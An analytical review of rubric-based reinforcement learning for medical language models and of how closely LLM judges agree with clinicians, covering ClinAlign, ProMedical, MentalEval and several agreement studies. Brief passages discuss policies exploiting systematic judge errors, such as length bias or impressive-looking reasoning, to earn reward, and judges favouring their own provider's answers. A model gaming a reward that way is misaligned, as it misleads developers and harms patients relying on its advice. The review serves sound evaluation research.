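Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 physicians to produce new criteria for *ClinAlign*. The team, led from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, had first tried ordinary fine-tuning, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to 3,000 HealthBench questions with the rubrics in view. The model's score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on new questions showed no lasting improvement, so the team turned to reinforcement learning with rubric rewards.

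They began with 103,575 queries from public preference datasets, each with two answers. Many came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical queries. The existing labels mostly reflected general users' preferences, so three physicians independently relabelled each pair.

All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, and the majority's choice became the preference label. Two physicians therefore agreed on about 70% of pairs on average, and Cohen's kappa among the physicians was a moderate 0.47. A physician agreed with the original user on 60–64% of pairs.

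GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria from the question, both answers and the physicians' choice. One physician then corrected errors, clarified vague items and suggested missing ones. A second physician audited the changes, and the team accepted a rubric only if both agreed. About 75% of rubrics passed in the first round, 15% in the second and 9% in the third.

The physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, which cost $15,173, or $2.16 per question. That is cheap, but they averaged only 5.4 minutes per question. If the total covers all the work, they had about a minute for each preference label, review or audit, which is very little time to check up to 20 criteria. Haste may partly explain why so many drafts passed in the first round.

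### From revised criteria to reusable principles

Physicians could not review criteria for every new question. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the physicians kept making similar edits, and condensed the patterns into 119 principles. GPT-5.1 first sorted the revised rubrics by urgency, whether important information was missing, the user's expertise and 21 types of task. Within each category, a program grouped similar criteria and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence. These two steps were repeated until a handful of candidate principles remained, which physicians edited and merged.

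One principle covers questions that may involve an emergency. It requires the policy to explain calmly how serious the situation may be, then give ordered steps, including what to avoid, which symptoms to monitor and when to seek care.

To produce criteria for a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the question and retrieves the matching principles. It would probably classify the message about the feverish infant as a possible emergency from a layperson who has left out important details. It would then turn the principles into specific criteria, such as asking the baby's age. The team did this for 16,872 more questions, but physicians did not review the resulting rubrics.

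The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO. The last column gives scores on the safety and ethics questions of LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

| Criteria used in training | Questions | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 7,034 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 7,034 | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
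| Criteria from principles | 7,034 | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Criteria from principles, more questions | 23,906 | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.1's drafts account for most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points there and 4.1 on the full benchmark. Lyu and colleagues write that the revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the policy trained on unrevised drafts scored higher on safety and ethics. The drafts also reflected clinical judgement, because GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferred answer. A comparison with drafts written from the original users' labels would have shown how much the physicians' preferences contributed.

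The principles worked about as well as question-by-question revision, which is the paper's most useful result for anyone with a limited budget. But three of the four ways of sorting questions resemble distinctions that HealthBench's physicians used, so the principles may suit this benchmark especially well. It is also unclear why more questions helped, because training usually levelled off within 20 steps. If each step used 64 questions, as the stated batch size suggests, the policy had trained on only about 1,280 of them by then.

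ClinAlign's larger model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 31.6 for o3 and 34.7 for Baichuan-M2. The smaller model scored 27.2, close to the 27.5 that ORBIT had already reached without new criteria from physicians. Lyu and colleagues object that ORBIT risks overfitting to the benchmark because it derives its criteria from HealthBench examples. ClinAlign's criteria come from separate questions, so its similar score is stronger evidence of general improvement.

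### Safety as a veto

ClinAlign and Health-SCORE still combine everything into one score. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue against both this and plain preference pairs. A pairwise label doesn't record why an answer won, so a reward model may learn to associate safety with fluent writing. When errors are only deductions from a single score, enough good content can make up for a dangerous mistake. Under HealthBench's formula, for example, a complete reply that recommends a cold bath for the infant still earns half the available points.

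The team, from the healthcare arm of the Chinese company iFlytek, gives each answer three scores. *S₁* measures proficiency as the weighted share of ordinary criteria met. *S₂* counts extra merits such as empathy, and *S₃* counts safety violations. When two answers compete, the one with fewer violations wins. Proficiency matters only if they tie on safety, and extra merits only if they also tie on proficiency. For reinforcement learning, the team combines the scores as follows:

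$$r = \mathrm{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\ 0,\ 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

The clip keeps the positive part between 0 and 1 + β, and λ is the penalty for each violation. Suppose β is 0.2, λ is 1.2 and no answer has extra merits. The complete reply to the parent scores 1.0 without the cold bath and −0.2 with it. A safe reply that names the emergency signs but doesn't ask the baby's age scores 0.625 and an empty reply scores 0, so the dangerous reply now ranks last.

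Geng and colleagues claim that the veto stops training from ever leading to unsafe answers, but GRPO would still reinforce the most complete reply in a group where every reply recommends a cold bath. The veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, since one false alarm would rank a perfect answer below an empty one.

Clinicians helped to shape the criteria by correcting rubrics that were then used as examples in a prompt. Gemini 3 Pro wrote rubrics for about 50,000 medical instructions. In each cycle, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500, which were added to the prompt for the next cycle. Experts eventually accepted 96.4% of the generated rubrics. GPT-4.1 then judged which criteria each answer met, and its labels matched those of human experts 93.2% of the time.

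The team used these labels to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads one criterion together with the question and answer, a method they call explicit criteria injection. A pair of answers with ten criteria becomes ten training examples, each with its own preference label. For example, the complete reply with the cold bath would win on asking the baby's age but lose on avoiding harmful advice. When the team removed the criterion from the input, the model's accuracy at choosing the better answer fell from 88.5% to 83.2%, which supports their case against a single overall judgement.

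To test the reward model, licensed physicians checked answers to 795 other questions against every criterion. The weighted kappa between physicians was 0.88. The table shows how often each model agreed with the physicians' preferences.

| Judge | Overall ranking | Safety criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| ProMedical reward model (from Qwen3-8B) | 86.6% | 87.4% |

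The reward model clearly outperformed GPT-5 on safety, though the safety test had only 230 pairs. The abstract attributes gains of 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety to training the policy, but these match the differences between the first and last rows, which measure judging. In two ablation tables, the reward model and the trained policy have identical scores on all three components, which is very unlikely if the team measured them separately. A chart from Geng and colleagues shows that their policy scored higher on HealthBench than policies trained with UltraMedical's data or the *Rubrics as Rewards* method. This is better evidence that the policy improved, although the physicians' verdicts on the 795 questions do not cover the policy's answers.

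### Training the judge on clinicians' choices

Better criteria don't help if the judge misapplies them. In *MentalHospital* (July 2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues, a group led from Chongqing University, trained judges on clinicians' choices. They built a simulated psychiatric hospital from 1,193 anonymised patient records. The model under test interviews a patient played by another model, orders examinations, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. Five judges, together called MentalEval, rate empathy, interviewing, clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and treatment from 1 to 5. Each is a separately trained Qwen3-8B that explains its rating.

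To collect training data, the team ran 20 language models through 200 cases three times each. Five judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then rated each stage of the encounter using a rubric that experts had agreed on. When enough of the five gave the same rating, the team fine-tuned the new judges on the matching explanations. The team set the disputed cases aside for clinicians.

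For each disputed case, a clinician read the original material and all five ratings with their explanations, then chose the best. If the ratings were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, for example, and the clinician chose one of the 3s, both 3s became preferred answers and the other three became rejected ones, which gave up to six preference pairs. DPO then trained the judge on these pairs as it would train a policy on answers to patients.

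This uses clinicians' time well, because they see only the cases where the models disagree. But if the five models share a mistake, their rating enters the training data without a clinician seeing it. DPO also treats a rating one point away from the clinician's choice as no better than one three points away.

The team tested on 40 new cases and kept only items on which three experts gave the same rating. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. This is a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered ratings in which an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. The table shows averages across the five judges.

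| Judge | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.759 | 36% | 0.71 |
| After fine-tuning on model ratings | 0.879 | 64% | 0.38 |
| After DPO on clinicians' choices | 0.944 | 79% | 0.21 |

Both steps helped. Exact agreement is easier to interpret than weighted kappa. The untrained empathy judge had a weighted kappa of 0.677 but matched the experts' rating only 22.5% of the time. The team kept only items that the experts rated unanimously, which removed the cases they found hardest to rate, so agreement in practice would probably be lower.

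Yang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose LLM judges are not reliable enough for specialist assessment. Their empathy figures for "LLM-as-a-Judge" are identical to those for the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the comparison gives little evidence about a stronger judge such as GPT-5.5. Individual crowdworkers without specialist training reached a weighted kappa of 0.904, close to the trained empathy judge's 0.926.

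A bigger concern is that MentalEval rated human experts below QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, for diagnostic reasoning (2.54 versus 3.14 out of 5), even though the experts scored 83% on ranking the correct disorders and QwQ-32B scored 26%. The experts also received 1.22 for empathy, less than every model in the comparison. Yang and colleagues interpret this as showing that models and clinicians have complementary strengths. Another explanation is that the judges learned from model-written encounters and overrate that style. The test with expert ratings could not detect this because it used only model-generated responses. The team built MentalEval for evaluation and did not use it as a training reward. A policy trained on its diagnostic rating might learn to write impressive reasoning without making better diagnoses.

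### What clinicians confirmed

The four designs used clinicians at different points and left different decisions to models.

| | What clinicians did | Clinicians involved | Left to models | Checked against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health-SCORE** | Wrote the original HealthBench criteria | 262, none newly recruited | Grouping and selecting criteria, scoring answers | No new checks |
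| **ClinAlign** | Labelled pairs, revised criteria, edited principles | 111 | Drafting criteria, applying principles to new questions, scoring answers | Criteria for 7,034 questions, and the 119 principles |
| **ProMedical** | Corrected batches of rubrics, labelled the test set | A panel of unspecified size | Writing most rubrics, labelling training answers, scoring | Samples of rubrics and labels, and the reward model's judgements |
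| **MentalEval** | Chose between ratings in disputed cases | One per disputed case, three per test item | Settling undisputed cases, rating encounters | The judges' ratings |

Human experts' labels confirm two of the gains, both in judging. MentalEval's ratings moved closer to those of psychiatric experts, and ProMedical's reward model predicted physicians' preferences better than GPT-5 did. ProMedical also has some support from an outside benchmark, UltraMedical's. The team used ProMedical's rubrics to relabel UltraMedical's training pairs and trained a new reward model on them. Accuracy on the benchmark, which appears to be the set of 777 expert-labelled pairs, rose from 80.5% to 83.6%. Rubrics made by ORBIT's method gave 81.6%.

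The improvements in the trained policies' answers were measured using other models' verdicts. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria used to test Health-SCORE and ClinAlign, but GPT-4.1 decided whether the answers met them. Lyu and colleagues chose their training judge, Qwen3-32B, based on its 87.6% agreement with GPT-4.1 across 11,446 verdicts. If both models wrongly accept the same kind of answer, the policy gets credit for it in both training and testing.

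## How often model judges agree with clinicians, 2024–2026

Most of the reported gains from rubric training are measured by LLM judges, so their value depends on how closely those judges agree with clinicians. Many studies since 2024 have measured this agreement, with results ranging from almost perfect to little better than chance. The results vary partly because judges tend to do better on narrow questions than on broad ones. Much of the remaining variation comes from the researchers' choice of statistic, test answers and clinicians.

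### The pooled figures

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 healthcare studies that used an LLM judge and appeared between January 2023 and February 2026. Seven are from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The review collects the three measures of agreement with human experts that the studies reported most often.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
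|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Together, these pools cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, or just over a quarter, and probably slightly fewer because at least one study appears to be in two of them. They may also overstate agreement between judges and clinicians, because a team that finds poor agreement will probably rewrite the prompt or change the model before publishing.

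The three medians also come from different studies. With two equally common labels, raw agreement of 0.83 corresponds to a kappa of 0.66, while a kappa of 0.78 requires raw agreement of 0.89. The studies that reported kappa either had better judges or easier tasks, or used scales with more labels, where chance agreement is lower. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the clinician has a correlation of 1.0 and a raw agreement of zero.

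One study in the review reported both raw agreement (0.80) and kappa (0.59) for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues use it to illustrate how kappa drops when one rating dominates. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which fits that explanation only if the scale had more than two labels. With two labels, that level of chance agreement would mean an almost even split, whereas on a five-point scale it would mean that both raters favoured the same rating and each used it about 70% of the time.

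The type of task explains part of the range. When four models scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, their averaged ratings reached 0.96 raw agreement with human reviewers. In another study, a judge checked 13,290 separate statements from hospital summaries and reached 0.89. Agreement was 0.73 for counselling replies, where the criteria were more subjective, and GPT-4o's safety scores for counselling had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores. But the subject alone does not explain the differences, because the highest correlation in the pool, 0.94, came from DeepSeek-R1 on one part of a rubric for psychosocial safety.

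GPT-5.2 had the lowest raw agreement, 0.66, but it may not be the worst judge. It had to decide whether a biomedical term and a database entry matched exactly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all. If those four labels were equally common, 0.66 would be a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.55. Agreement of 0.73 on two equally common labels would be a kappa of only 0.46.

For medical images, the review lists a kappa of 0.88 for GPT-4o, the highest in its pool. But the model was assessing image quality, which is a very different task from judging whether a radiology report describes the right findings. Preference pairs for chest X-rays depend on that second kind of judgement.

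Li and colleagues know of no large study that changed one feature of a judge at a time while keeping the clinical task fixed. The link between narrow tasks and high agreement therefore rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. The review's observation that groups of judges score near the top has the same weakness, because the group that scored 0.96 was also grading multiple-choice questions.

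### Narrow tasks with the evidence supplied

Clinical summaries are among the best-studied material for judges, because the source notes are available and experts have developed forms for scoring the summaries. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested judges using one such form, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854) and took 22 seconds per summary. The median difference between its scores and the humans' was zero, so it did not consistently score higher or lower than they did. Reasoning models did better than other models, including those trained specifically for the task, and better than groups of models working together.

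But in another study of clinical summaries, which Li and colleagues also cover, model judges were poor at assessing redundancy, coherence, grammar and hallucinations. Their scores sometimes followed the experts' scores less closely than those from BERTScore, which only measures text similarity. A good result from one model on one scoring form is therefore weak evidence that model judges assess summaries well in general.

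The strongest result for patient questions comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and a virtual assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians classified each exchange independently, then settled disagreements by discussion, bringing in a third physician when necessary.

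Each response fell into one of four categories. If the question was within the assistant's remit, the response was either correct or faulty, and missing an emergency counted as a fault. If the question was outside the remit, such as one about insurance, the assistant had either properly declined or wrongly engaged. The judge received the question, the response, the type of surgery and excerpts from approved clinical guidance. Its prompt set out the physicians' rules as a sequence of decisions. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians invented, then froze it before the test on real patients.

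The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The table merges the four categories into correct and incorrect handling.

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 878 | 35 | 913 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| **Total** | 928 | 357 | 1,285 |

Physicians rejected 28% of the responses, and the judge identified 90% of those. This result is far more useful than a high average on a test with few errors. The assistant's overall accuracy was 71.1% by the judge's ratings and 72.2% by the physicians'. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats all exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed about 11 on average.

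The judge found most of the assistant's errors even though both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In addition to the excerpts the assistant had retrieved, the judge could consult a wider set of approved clinical material that the assistant could not. A training judge that receives only an answer and a short rubric lacks this advantage, unless the rubric contains the facts it needs.

### Accuracy, empathy and completeness in eye care

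The same judge can rate one quality well and another badly. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions from comments on YouTube videos about eye disease. Four models answered each question under four prompts, producing 6,400 answers. Two LLM judges compared every answer with a reference answer, and a third broke ties. The judges marked each answer as accurate or not, and rated its completeness and empathy from 1 to 3.

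A senior ophthalmologist and a resident independently rated 640 of the answers by the same rules. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters.

| Quality | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other, but on completeness it agreed with them less. To rate completeness, a rater has to work out which parts of a rambling comment are medical questions and then check whether the answer addresses each one. The doctors also found this harder than judging empathy. A HealthBench-style rubric lists the required content in advance, so a judge that uses one may do better than 0.436. Completeness still deserves attention because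 it improved most when developers trained policies on rubrics.

The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, with a language model tidying the text, so the judge was comparing each answer with that doctor's opinion. This may be why, on accuracy, the judge agreed more with the ophthalmologist than with the resident.

The researchers also chose the 640 answers so that the judge had marked about half of them inaccurate. In the full set of 6,400, it marked fewer than 5% inaccurate. The judge's raw agreement with the ophthalmologist was 89.5%. If its "accurate" and "inaccurate" verdicts were each right at that rate, raw agreement on the full set would be the same, but kappa would fall from 0.79 to about 0.40. The actual kappa for the full set depends on how the judge's mistakes were divided between the two verdicts. Balancing the sample was a sensible way to test the judge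 on errors, but the resulting kappa does not describe its performance on everyday answers.

### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) is one of the most carefully designed of the detailed studies, and its results are the least encouraging. It compared LLM judges with local clinicians on questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice.

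The test used a random sample of 524 entries, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. The paper calls these entries query–response pairs, but each had up to six answers, five from language models and one from a Rwandan clinician, so the raters scored about 3,000 answers.

Six general practitioners from a district hospital, with three to five years of experience, did the human scoring. They worked in two groups of three, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and demographic bias. They then met to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 entries on which the evaluators still differed by more than a point.

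Five models judged the same answers with the same criteria. Their prompt included four examples of human scoring and an instruction to ignore length. Williams and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate the average score that each judge and the clinicians gave on each criterion. They called a judge equivalent to the clinicians if there was at least a 95% probability that the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other.

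| Judge | Criteria with equivalent scores, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |
| Jury, equal weights | 1 |
| Jury, best fitted weights | 5 |

The paper's discussion lists one criterion for GPT-5, not two. Across all criteria combined, none of the five judges was equivalent to the clinicians. GPT-5 was generally stricter than the clinicians and Gemini more lenient. Claude was close to them but too inconsistent to meet the rule for equivalence.

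Combining judges into a jury helped little. The best jury gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16, and matched the clinicians on one more criterion than Claude did alone. This gain may be overstated, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same clinicians' scores they used for the comparison. A jury with equal weights, which needed no human scores to set up, matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

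Every judge and jury failed to match clinicians' ratings of demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, whereas the clinicians scored some answers lower. This criterion would give GRPO almost no signal as a training reward. A developer who added it to a rubric might also take the high scores as evidence that the policy treated all groups fairly.

The equivalence rule compares average scores, which limits its use for choosing training judges. A judge could pass by giving the right average while ranking the answers in the wrong order. A judge that is one point too strict on every answer would fail, although GRPO would cancel the offset. The study also measured agreement on individual answers, which is more relevant to training. The table gives weighted kappa and Kendall's tau-b, which measures how closely two raters' orderings of the answers match, with 0 for no relation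 and 1 for full agreement.

| Pair of raters | Weighted kappa | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The same judge, run again | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The judges' rankings matched the clinicians' only weakly, which is a more serious problem for training than strictness or leniency.

The models also agreed with each other far more than with the clinicians, so a second judge's agreement is poor evidence that the first was right. This weakens the case for choosing a training judge by its agreement with a stronger model, as the ClinAlign team did.

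The clinicians' kappa of 0.32 seems low for raters who had discussed their scores until they were within a point of each other. The reason may be that most answers received a 4 or a 5, in which case a one-point disagreement is as large as the differences between answers and lowers kappa considerably. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that covers a whole group of raters, was slightly higher for the clinicians (0.55) than for the models (0.50). The paper's conclusion that models are more consistent than clinicians therefore holds for pairs of raters but not for the groups as a whole.

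A clinician received about $9.17 for each answer, while Claude, the most expensive judge, cost $0.12. The low cost makes judges attractive for screening out very poor models. Williams and colleagues consider this use defensible but think it is premature to replace human evaluators. They deliberately used a simple prompt and gave the models no Rwandan guidelines. Adding the guidelines might narrow the gap, since the Mayo Clinic's judge did well with approved guidance in its prompt.

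### The choice of reference standard

OpenAI got a much better result when it tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on HealthBench. The model agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. Williams and colleagues point to differences in the criteria. HealthBench's judge decides whether an answer meets a criterion, whereas the Rwandan study asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on broad qualities. The Rwandan clinicians also discussed their scores, while HealthBench's physicians worked independently.

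Disagreement among clinicians limits how often a model judge can agree with them. Suppose every answer is either acceptable or not, and each clinician classifies it correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians will agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of answers. A model judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with either clinician on 81.5%, and a perfect judge will agree on only 85%.

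A judge can therefore agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other because it makes fewer random errors. This may explain the accuracy and empathy results in the ophthalmology study. But the arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. If a judge and a clinician both accept the same outdated advice, their agreement rises even though both are wrong.

A verdict reached by discussion usually contains fewer random errors than one person's opinion. If the Mayo Clinic's physicians were right 95% of the time after discussion, a perfect judge could reach 95% agreement with them, and the model judge's 93.1% would be close to that limit. Researchers can raise agreement further by dropping cases where experts disagree, as the UltraMedical and MentalEval teams did.

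*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) most clearly shows how the reference standard affects measured agreement. GPT-4 compared medical summaries by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Four medical experts did the same for 246 pairs from five datasets. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with at least one expert on 83% of the pairs, but the same verdicts agreed with the experts' majority on only about 51%.

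The 83% figure is high mainly because the experts disagreed so often. Chen and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 19.2% among all four. When two experts choose the first summary and two call a tie, two of the judge's three possible verdicts match at least one expert. When the experts' votes cover all three options, every verdict does. If all four experts agreed on 19.2% of pairs, a judge choosing at random would match at least one of them on between 60% and 87% of pairs, depending on how the other votes were spread. Random guessing could therefore produce the 83% figure.

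GPT-4's agreement with the majority, a harder test, was also unimpressive. The experts' overall verdict was a tie on an average of 48.5% of pairs, so always answering "tie" would have done almost as well. A more detailed prompt, which defined the criteria and asked for step-by-step reasoning, raised Chen and colleagues' average agreement from about 48% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

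Li and colleagues report both numbers for this study and warn that raw agreement depends on the reference standard. Their pooled range starts at 0.66, so it excludes the 0.51.

A judge that agrees reasonably well with physicians can still change a study's conclusion. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested an error-checking tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The study, a collaboration with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians looked for errors in the visit records of clinicians with and without the tool, and GPT-4.1 also rated the visits.

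| Reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment errors | 13% | 22% |

Both sets of ratings favour the tool, but the benefit for treatment looks about 1.7 times as large in GPT-4.1's ratings as in the physicians'. The physicians may have made more random errors, which tend to make a real difference between two groups look smaller. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may have been biased towards records shaped by the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The percentages fit either explanation, so deciding between them would require examining the visits on which the physicians and GPT-4.1 disagreed.

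Agreement statistics cannot show who is right when a judge and clinicians differ. Williams and colleagues note that the judge may differ because it is closer to the right answer, and that medicine often has no independent definition of "right". Clinical guidelines help, but they leave many cases to individual judgement, and many poorer countries lack a full set. Human ratings also vary. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that subjectivity and a lack of standard measures were common weaknesses in healthcare studies with human raters.

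The most useful test of a judge used in training would compare it with several clinicians who first work independently and then settle their disagreements. Their separate verdicts show how much disagreement is normal, and the settled verdict is a fairer target for the judge. The Mayo Clinic study collected both. Most published figures include only one, which makes it hard to tell a poor judge from a poor reference standard.

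### Changes in the answers being judged

Agreement also depends on the text the judge receives. In one study covered by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, but its kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. The model and the general task stayed the same.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that LLM judges' verdicts also depended on which model wrote the answers. The judges had to decide whether two answers to a French medical question meant the same thing. They included general models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models adapted to medicine. A developer who checks a judge on GPT-5.1's answers and then uses it to train a small Qwen model has therefore not tested it on the kind of answers it will score.

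Language made a smaller difference in Rwanda. For four of the five judges, average scores were further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English, although Gemini's change could have been due to chance. MedGemma's gap grew most, by 0.24 points on the five-point scale, while Claude's grew by 0.05. GPT-OSS's scores were 0.13 points closer to the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda. Judging in Kinyarwanda also cost 4–11% more. Only 108 entries were in Kinyarwanda, so these figures are less certain than the English ones.

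## Systematic errors of model judges on medical text, 2025–2026

Agreement statistics measure how often a judge differs from clinicians, but most show little about the direction of the differences. Direction often matters more than frequency for training, because random errors tend to average out over many labels, while a policy can learn to exploit a consistent error.

### Random and systematic error

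Suppose clinicians prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a judge copies their choices but flips 15% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry score gap between the answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, weakening the training signal, but A still ranks first, as it would at any random flip rate below 50%.

If a judge rates quality correctly but adds 0.05 for every 100 words, a 400-word answer with a quality of 0.60 scores 0.80, while a better 150-word answer with a quality of 0.70 scores 0.775. The better answer loses every time, so training a reward model on more of these labels only reinforces the wrong order. The judge could still do well in an agreement test, because it ranks answers of similar length correctly.

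An error that adds the same amount to every answer cancels out in GRPO. The damaging errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its length, its author or a missing warning.

### Leniency when patient information is missing

A safe reply to an incomplete question recognises that something is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether model judges notice when a reply fails to do this. It took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models answered each conversation, and the same four then judged all 200 answers. An answer passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

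Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had voted. One clinician passed 52% and the other 70%.

| Judge | Answers passed | Difference from the stricter clinician | Difference from the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
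| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

In almost all disagreements with the stricter clinician, the judge was more lenient. GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that this clinician rejected and rejected only one that the clinician passed. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed with each other on just 74% of answers (kappa 0.47), so how lenient a judge appears depends heavily on which clinician it is compared with. Similarly, in the ophthalmology study, Bulla and colleagues found that both their judge and the resident gave higher scores for completeness and empathy than the senior ophthalmologist did.

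Collaco and colleagues found no systematic leniency or harshness in the Mayo Clinic's judge, which worked from approved clinical guidance.

Afrasyab's deletions were crude. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the labelled answers, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. When a message broke off mid-word, the judges' average pass rate was 27 points above the consensus pass rate of the two clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician. When it ended at a natural boundary, the gap was only 4 points, but that group had just 12 answers. However, the gap was 29 points for clinical questions in which Afrasyab judged that relevant information had actually been removed.

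This kind of leniency would not cancel out in GRPO. If a judge passes both a reply that asks a feverish infant's age and a reply that gives confident advice without knowing it, the two get the same reward, so training does not favor asking.

Afrasyab compared several ways of combining the four judges' votes. A rule that required only two of the four votes passed 16 answers that the stricter clinician had rejected. Requiring all four votes cut this to 8 and raised kappa with that clinician from 0.30 to 0.56. Grok alone did about as well, with 9 such answers and a kappa of 0.55, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four judges passed.

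### Favouring answers from the same provider

GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own answers in the same experiment, while the other three judges passed 70% of them on average. Part of the 16-point gap comes from general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also passed other models' answers about 5 points more often than the other judges did. Subtracting those 5 points leaves 11. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. The overall association is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the effect for GPT-5.5 alone is not.

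The choice of judge changed the ranking of the four models. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, 14% of its own answers were rated overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four. With the other three judges, the figure was 30%, and GPT-5.5 fell behind Grok.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in much more data in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They took 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards for medical students. Five models answered each question, and ten physicians shared the work of labelling the answers as correct or incorrect. Nine models, including those five, then judged the same answers.

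Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points less favourably. Judges also favoured answers from related models, such as another size of Gemma, in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. These figures may overstate favouritism because, unlike Afrasyab's, they include each judge's general leniency.

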